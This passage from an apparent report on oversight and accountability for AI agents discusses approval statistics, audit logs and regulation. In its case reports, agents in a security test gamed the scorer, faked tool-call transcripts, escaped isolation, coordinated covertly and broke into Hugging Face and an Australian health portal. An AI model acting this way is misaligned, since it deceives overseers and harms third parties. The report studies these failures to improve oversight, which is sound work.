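meaning that somebody is in C but not in A. A reviewer who reads one email sees one member of C and learns nothing about A. Reading all 220 does not help either, because an email to someone who never consented looks the same as an email to a client who did.

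A company could find the breach by comparing the list of recipients with its consent records, so Voroshilov goes too far in concluding that it appears only in the sequence of searches the agent ran. The searches are still useful because they show near misses. Even with the conditions stated, in each of the 15 runs the agent ran at least one search that dropped a condition. In 11 of those runs it contacted nobody outside the authorised group, so a log of sent emails would show no fault.

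The paper also tested a software check that refused any email to an ineligible contact. With the vague instructions unchanged, the check stopped every improper email in 15 runs. But the agent kept trying, and in two of the runs nobody received an update. When the agent also had clear instructions and a search tool limited to eligible contacts, it did the job in about half as many steps.

The simulation shows that such a breach can happen, but not how common it is. It used one task and mainly one model, and Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, scored the breaches alone. Even if such breaches are rare, a reviewer who checks outputs one at a time can miss them. For example, if two of forty supplier payments pay the same invoice, each payment still matches an invoice, and a treasurer who opens them one at a time is unlikely to notice the duplicate.

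### How often people say yes

Agent developers hold most of the data on how people approve agents' actions in real use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Anthropic believes that an approval rate this high means many users click without reading. The rate alone cannot show that, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse, though someone may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. In the company's own experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which is stronger evidence of inattention.

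The 97% also excludes every request that users had arranged not to see. By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Volunteers in approval experiments have to answer the requests they are shown, so those experiments cannot measure how many people would rather not be asked. A company that relies on its staff to approve agents' actions should count the sessions without approval requests as well as the answers to requests.

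Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study. New users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

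Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way to supervise, provided they notice the problems. The interruption rate cannot show whether they do, because it doesn't include the problems they missed. The trend may also exaggerate how much individuals change, since people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

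Anthropic found that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that some of the reduction in supervision was justified.

In August 2026, the company made a model the default approver for several of its plans. It had compared manual approval with approval by the model in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the model.

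This comparison does not establish that either arrangement is safer, because users chose their own and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions under one arrangement, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if the arrangement were no safer. Another model graded the harm, and the figures appear in an announcement promoting the product.

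### Who gave the approval

A record of an approval may not show whether a person gave it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude was set to "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved an action without telling the user, and in one test it let the agent create an email draft. ChatGPT's agent mode gave users no way to approve or refuse actions in its remote browser.

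An audit trail should record whether a person or a model gave each approval, and whether the person had a chance to refuse. Otherwise, a company that counts approvals may credit its staff with decisions they never saw.

Some products also make it hard to supervise an agent once it has started. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, lists five in which users cannot easily intervene until the agent finishes. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. These figures describe the products' built-in features, and firms may add their own controls.

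### More work for the same reviewers

If agents produce more work, somebody has to review it or accept it unread. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that have adopted the automatic approver, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). More productive developers may simply have adopted it sooner.

A company's acceptance rate can be a misleading measure of whether reviewers are keeping up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team receives 100 changes a week, 10 of them defective, and that reviewers reject 8 of the defective changes and nothing else. They accept 92 changes, 2 of them defective. Agents then double the output to 200 changes, 20 of them defective. Reviewers have no extra time and catch only half of the defective changes, so they accept 190 changes. The acceptance rate rises only from 92% to 95%, while the number of defective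 changes accepted each week rises from 2 to 10.

The acceptance rate has risen only from 92% to 95%, while the number of accepted defects has risen fivefold. The number of changes the team later reverses may not reveal the problem, because the team reverses a defective change only if someone finds the defect. Acceptance and reversal rates can therefore stay steady whether reviewers are handling a higher volume well or have stopped looking closely.

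Baumann and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in SWE-chat. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where developer and agent wrote the code together. The researchers note that developers may have kept more because the agent's code was more suitable, or because they examined it less.

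Security scans give some support to the second explanation. A scanner flagged about 3.2 times as many new vulnerabilities per line kept in the almost entirely agent-written code as in the jointly written code. But the projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner's warning is not a confirmed vulnerability.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Logs of real use record work done under conditions that experimenters find hard to reproduce, such as deadlines, long projects and people's freedom to switch off the controls. But experimenters did not plant the errors, so nobody knows how many there were.

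Complaint rates alone cannot separate how often agents' reports are false from how often users notice a false report and object. If 10% of reports are false throughout, but the share of those that users notice and object to falls from 60% to 40%, complaints fall from 6% of reports to 4%, although the agents are no more honest. The decline in complaints that Tang and colleagues found could therefore mean that agents had improved, that developers were checking less, or both.

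Many false reports probably drew no objection from developers. The 1,221 episodes of misreporting in SWE-chat came from a version with 5,785 sessions, so developers objected to a false report in at most 21% of sessions. Yang and colleagues examined just one report per session and found unfaithful claims in 37%. The comparison is rough because the two studies define a false report differently and used different samples of sessions.

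A random sample of reports is better than a set of complaints because it includes work that nobody questioned, but it still misses anything that left no record. Developers who gave up on a session may never have published its log. Yang and colleagues also could not judge claims that depended on missing files or screenshots, or detect breaches of requirements that nobody had mentioned in the session.

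## Case reports: what records and sign-off showed after things went wrong

Sometimes the injured party notices a failure before the operator does. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who operated the agent and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health-statistics service in June.

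In both cases, published documents at least partly answer the questions a principal would ask about a bad certificate: what the agents were allowed to do, who let them continue, which records made it possible to reconstruct events, who told whom and when, and who accepted responsibility.

### A test that nobody stopped

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a given security flaw to break into a practice target. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. The agents had instructions to use only the flaw named in the task, and each was supposed to work alone. Nobody had authorised them to exchange messages, go online or touch another company's systems.

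Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When agents could not pass a task honestly, they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene:

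- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of the internal software store that held the board. They took the store offline, and a rebuilt one replaced it.
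- On 7 July, the cybersecurity tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board or did not see what the agents' messages meant. Responders had connected the board to the test more than a week earlier. Better logging would not have fixed this, because the company already had the relevant evidence. It apparently had not reached the people with the most authority to act on it.

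Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, if the teams that receive a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This will presumably interrupt some harmless runs. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

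OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that those methods would catch a different incident.

### Finding out which agents took part

OpenAI discovered the connection to the Hugging Face attack while investigating a 19 July alert about agents' activity inside its own systems. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI system.

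According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. It could describe in detail what the intruder had done, but not who it was. OpenAI had records of the agents but had not realised that they had attacked Hugging Face. Comparing the two sets of records identified the intruder within a day.

Working out which agents had taken part took much longer, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they identified them in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

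The two main records available were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had reasoned and done. The copy held about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. Agents began their messages with the same two letters, so software could pick them out.

The first 285 or so transcripts OpenAI provided came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so they could not show how many agents had used the board without joining the attack. OpenAI later ran a simple text search for mentions of the board and found 1,196 transcripts. The investigators concluded from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

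To check for missing agents, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript containing the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the collection captured only a little over 90% of that activity. The check follows the same reasoning as Brömme's coverage ratio. With a sample of only 100, about 3% of the board's messages could still have come from agents outside the collection, even if the investigators had traced every message they drew.

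| Record | Who wrote it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message board | The agents | Agents tried to edit or delete entries, and also communicated elsewhere |
| Transcripts | OpenAI's software | Gaps, no times for individual actions, and some results that agents had faked |
| Hugging Face's event records | Hugging Face | They did not identify the operator |

Only the last of these was independent of both the agents and OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletion from the board but could not rule one out.

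Some messages on the board also looked like sign-off. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Agents also marked shared resources with words such as "owner", "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP". No person had granted any of these powers, so the assignments did not authorise the agents that received them to attack anyone. A reader who had only the messages might miss this and take them for the records of a well-run project.

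### Faked entries and an unreliable reader

OverclaimBench cited at least 96 transcripts with faked tool calls from this investigation. Agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so some developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to notice.

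OpenAI, however, reported on the same day that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task. An auditor would want to know which log each statement refers to, and to compare the two copies of the 96 transcripts.

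The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that took some time to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The count of about 1,200 participants is fairly safe from this problem, because a text search gives nearly the same number and anyone with the data could repeat it. The findings about the agents' motives depend much more on which material the model selected and how it summarised that material.

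### The Medicare portal

The agent in the Australian case had the ordinary task of researching public spending on medical care. It ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it obtained both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency in charge of the Medicare health insurance scheme. The agent was authorised to do research, but not to open private files.

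Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The delays below use Australian time.

| Period | Days | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, after the first day, staff at Services Australia |
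| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office and other government bodies as well |

OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so it may have known for longer than 29 days. It found the breach in a review of billions of past runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident. So a record of the agent's actions had existed since June, but nobody had examined it.

The company then emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the late notice. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but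 the warning also took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), a post on a small news site, Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server, but OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI's email of 10 September, which the press later obtained, acknowledged that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. If Novaknown described the published account correctly, OpenAI's public statement left out a relevant fact that the company had told the agency. Both the company and the government said there was no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

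### An apology, and the reasons for the delay

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company should have handled its responsibilities better. He did not blame the agent or an individual employee.

Kwon said OpenAI delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said staff chose the inbox because they had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Neither reason involves a lack of records. OpenAI had enough evidence to write the incident down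 in August, but apparently had no rule that a confirmed breach must be reported to a named person at the other organisation by a fixed date.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even when it has only partial information. It had reported a later incident to New South Wales within 48 hours, much faster than 29 days. However, this is a single case and came after heavy criticism.

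He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI, which caused the breach, thus held the best evidence of it and could decide whether to reveal it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that such notice was at their discretion. The government has since promised a law to make it mandatory.

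No penalty has followed. According to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an account from the news aggregator HeadTopics, the federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In this case, accepting responsibility meant apologising, testifying and promising to act differently.

### Dividing the fault

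Factors outside OpenAI contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in another company's software. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended, and the impossible tasks encouraged agents to cheat. But OpenAI chose the test, reduced the safeguards, gave many agents the same login and let the June run continue.

OpenAI also trained the model that did most of the damage, and found that some of this training had rewarded cheating and misuse of the systems around the model. Its report nevertheless calls the incident "an outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. That exact combination may well have been rare, but unauthorised access was not, since by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents involving its agents.

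Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A company can accept that an operator meant no harm and still expect it to be accountable for what its agents did.

Outside testers can make fault even harder to divide, because the developer and the tester may each hold only part of the record. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular as separate from this one. It would be sensible for a developer and an outside tester to agree before the test which systems are in scope, who keeps the network log, who can stop a run and who must warn an outsider. Otherwise, if a control is missing, each can say it expected the other to provide it.

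### An ordinary gap in the audit log

OpenAI told customers in an incident notice that it had failed to publish some audit log entries, a less dramatic fault but one closer to everyday sign-off. The missing entries covered changes to access keys, users, projects, service accounts, and spending or usage settings such as rate limits. The company warned that some logs might be incomplete and that this could hamper investigations or compliance work.

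As with the lost hour in Zhao's email case, an auditor could not use such a log to certify that nobody had changed a payments agent's access key during the fault.

OpenAI's fixes included an alarm for unexpected drops in the number of log entries of each type, and a second record of who made each change. The alarm would catch a sudden stop in logging, but it would be less likely to catch one missing entry of a type that normally appears once a month. The second record is more useful in that case.

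### Who decides what outsiders learn

A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. The Hugging Face incident showed that agents in separate sandboxes can fail to stay separate, and that an operator may not recognise its own agents' attack when the victim announces it. But outsiders depend on the companies involved for most of the evidence.

Wijk and colleagues published the terms they worked under. They took no payment except free computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the message boards that agents had used since May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's response.

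The investigators stated that their report notes wherever OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions. One such removal concerns how the company had trained and used the internal research model, which the investigators also could not run themselves. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not a check on the decision of 27 June. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the planned remedies would work, which METR acknowledges could take weeks or months.

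An accurate statement can still mislead readers. Dubach records that OpenAI revised its public account to say that its next model, Astra, was not involved. The technical report is consistent with this, but adds that a different model from the same family broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Dubach argues that revising an account is not a fault in itself if the company dates each revision and explains what changed, because readers can then see what the company knew at each stage.

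A finding of no incidents needs similar care. At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. By the test in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, outsiders would also need to know which runs those transcripts covered, how the search worked and how many known breaches it could find. In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, so its count of more than 100 organisations may rise.

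The detailed Medicare timeline is public because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the government's documents and a minister released them. The documents show almost hour by hour what Services Australia did with the email. What happened in the 29 days before it arrived is publicly known mainly from Kwon's explanation.

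## Law, standards and guidance: who answers for an error

In the Medicare case a senior executive apologised. No court could have held the agent accountable in his place, because an AI agent is not a legal person. It also owns nothing, so it could not pay a judgment against it.

Companies are legal persons only because the law makes them so, and a legislature could do the same for agents. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. One difficulty is that somebody would have to give the agent money to pay its debts. If an operator put 10,000 into an agent's account and the agent then lost a client 400,000, the operator could owe nothing beyond the 10,000.

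Contract law mostly treats agents as tools of whoever uses them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract that binds their users even if nobody reviewed the programs' actions.

### A chatbot's advice about a fare

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but another page of the site ruled out claims after travel. According to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused a partial refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

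Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He held that the airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements to customers were accurate, and that it had failed to do so. The tribunal ordered it to pay $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

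The decision does not bind any court. In a post to a private law mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Nobody seems to have presented evidence about who designed the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether to divide the loss between the airline and a supplier.

To win, Moffatt had to show a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The client of an outside accounts firm could bring the same kind of claim over a bad certificate. But the compliance agent's certificate for the supplier payment was accurate as worded, so the client would have to persuade a court that the wording was misleading. That would be harder if the certificate had included its assumptions and limits, as Brömme proposes,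 so including them protects the operator as well as the reader.

California has barred a version of Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. The accounts firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent set the field on its own, but it could argue that the client had approved the field as the test. The statute creates no new duty, so the client would still have to prove its case.

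### Four parties to one bad payment

If the company in the supplier case had outsourced its payments to an accounts firm that ran agents on another developer's model, each party's liability would have a different legal basis.

| Party | Usual ground of liability | In the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A defective product, or breach of its contract with the operator | The model followed a poor instruction, and the licence may cap any claim |
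| Operator | Carelessness, or breach of its contract with the principal | The accounts firm replaced a phone call with a field that an agent could set |
| User, here the principal | Its own debts and its own carelessness | The company probably still owes the real supplier, and may have given the firm a vague rule |
| Approver | Duties to an employer, a profession or a regulator | The treasurer released the run because of the certificate |

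An employer is normally liable to outsiders for the carelessness of its staff at work. A treasurer who makes a careless error might lose a bonus or a job, but a supplier harmed by it would sue the company.

Courts have divided losses of this kind in cases that involved no AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one American car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another for about $736,000 and sent the money to a fraudster who had got into the seller's email account. The seller had not secured its email, and the buyer paid without phoning to check the new payment details. A federal appeals court returned the case for trial on whether each dealer had taken ordinary care, and told the trial court to apportion the loss if neither had.

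### Logging and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who put a system on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. The duties on logs and human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess a person's credit. An agent that pays suppliers would not normally count as high-risk, so the accounts firm could use these rules only as a guide.

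- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

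These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job can become its provider and take on the provider's duties too.

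Article 12 does not specify who writes the log, so the agent's own software can write it and the deployer can store it. In Zhao's terms, an auditor would then have no protection against an omitted action. The six-month minimum is also short for annual audits, because a deployer that kept logs only that long would have lost half the year's logs by the time of the audit. The Act does require a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one.

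The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the log must identify both people. This is stricter than maker-checker, because neither person proposed the match. It would still give little protection if both relied on the same blurred photograph.

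The word "authority" in Article 26 matters for approvers because a reviewer without the power to refuse cannot oversee anything. But the Act sets no minimum time per decision and no share of planted errors that a reviewer must catch. A deployer could appoint a trained person, give them forty cases to review in ten minutes and claim to have complied. Whether a regulator would accept that claim is untested.

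Breaches of these articles can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is whichever is higher. The injured person receives none of that money and has to claim compensation under other laws.

### Defective software and missing evidence

One of those laws is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, though it has some defences, such as that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

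Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work, even if the data is also used privately. Someone whose house burned down because of a fault in a heating-control agent could claim, but the company that paid a fraudster could not, because it lost only money.

The directive's rules on evidence offer wider lessons. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This weakens the incentive, noted in Zhao's email case, to withhold an incriminating log. It helps less if the log no longer exists, because the manufacturer must disclose only evidence at its disposal. A separate presumption can help a claimant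 when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove.

If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from either, and the manufacturers must settle between themselves how to split it. A claim against a careless operator that is not a manufacturer still depends on national law, because the Commission withdrew a proposal on fault-based claims over AI in 2025.

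### What regulators ask of approvers

Guidance on agents has moved faster than legislation. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it to version 1.5 in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

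MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* says that, under the framework, organisations should make people "meaningfully accountable" by deciding in advance which steps are significant enough to need human approval. In the supplier case, the change of bank account would be a sensible checkpoint, because by the time of the payment run the treasurer has forty entries to approve and the false one looks like the rest.

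Under the framework described in Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, decision-makers, product teams and cybersecurity staff within the organisation should each have defined responsibilities, and contracts with outside suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection. The framework also recommends regular audits to guard against automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), real-time monitoring, and logs of an agent's planning and reasoning. These logs are the agent's own account, so they should not count as proof that it made a phone call, for example. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the May version added real-world cases on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias.

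The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, which create no new rules. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026), the FCA's paper contains 20 short case studies and covers tools a firm has built, bought or received inside another product.

The FCA warns that human review can turn into box-ticking and create false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain, as Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports. If a firm relies on staff to catch a model's errors, it should consider changing the model or how the model is used, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Senior managers need not be technical experts but must understand enough to challenge what they are told, and compliance, risk and audit staff need the authority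 to intervene.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes firms that had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. Some had added governance only after deployment, and when a risk emerged, nobody knew where to take it. Similarly, at OpenAI in June, evidence existed but did not reach the people who could have acted. The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their agents.

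Reports of near-misses may be more useful than any of this. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA has confirmed that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. A fraudulent payment that a clerk stops at the last minute is evidence about the checking agent that passed it, but it would never appear in a collection of failed runs.

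The same article covers a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The respondents do not represent the whole industry. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* describes a later statement on agents, in which the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent instructs and what liability they would incur. The regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the system.

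The framework by Reid and colleagues is a research report for the Australian government and imposes no duties. It classifies deployments by how far one organisation's control extends. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can stop or inspect any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar agents over public infrastructure, with no central authority.

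In the supplier case, the company's access to records depends on who runs the agents. A company that runs all the agents can demand any record. If the accounts firm runs the checking agent, the company can see that agent's log only if the contract provides for it. If the supplier's own agent sends the new bank details over the internet, the company may not know who operates it. Reid and colleagues conclude that the deploying organisation has steadily less access to the controls across these settings, so an approver may need evidence that nobody has promised to keep.

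| Guidance | What it asks of approvers | What it asks of records |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Human approval at significant checkpoints, with audits for automation bias | Logs of planning and reasoning, and real-time monitoring |
| FCA | Real challenge, enough understanding and authority to intervene | Documented approval of each use, an inventory of agents, and reports of near-misses |
| Reid and colleagues | Approval authorities and control owners appointed in advance | A link from every agent to a responsible party |

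### Auditing a developer and certifying a deployment

An FCA official argued that agents need continuous, conditional assurance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Much of the current activity on outside assurance instead concerns the companies that develop the models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Illinois SB 315 also deals with outside audits of developers.

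California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. A register helps a buyer find out who an auditor is, and a record of complaints could discourage the worst conduct. But auditors in Gujarat could also lose their certification, and many of them still invented readings. Who chooses and pays the auditor probably matters more than the register.

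An audit of a developer could establish whether the company follows its safety procedures and whether training rewards false reports. The treasurer would learn nothing from it about the field "bank change approved", which the accounts firm created long after the developer released the model.

Other certificates cover the organisation that uses AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. The organisation defines the scope, and a certifier compares its documents and practice with the standard, normally returning every year in a three-year cycle. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on event logs, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

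Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a process for deciding what its agents should log and who should review the logs. It does not establish that the logs are complete or that a given payment was right. A company could put the bank-change field through its risk process, judge the risk acceptable and keep its certificate. The certificate may also cover the company's software products but not its finance department, so a client should check the scope before relying on it.

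AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in 2025, assesses the product more directly, combining an audit of safeguards with repeated technical tests. The company also offers insurance for agents. An insurer has a reason to want accurate tests because it pays claims, but selling certificates also gives it a reason to keep customers satisfied. It would therefore be useful to know how much of each loss the insurer bears.

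| Object of the assessment | What a good result supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company follows its stated safety procedures | How a customer has set up the model |
| Management system | The organisation has a working process for managing AI | Whether a particular agent or payment is right |
| Agent product | The tested version withstood the tested failures | The customer's own prompts, permissions and unwritten requirements |
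| Deployed agent organisation | These agents, with these permissions and records, met a named standard over a stated period | Changes after that period, and anything missing from the standard |

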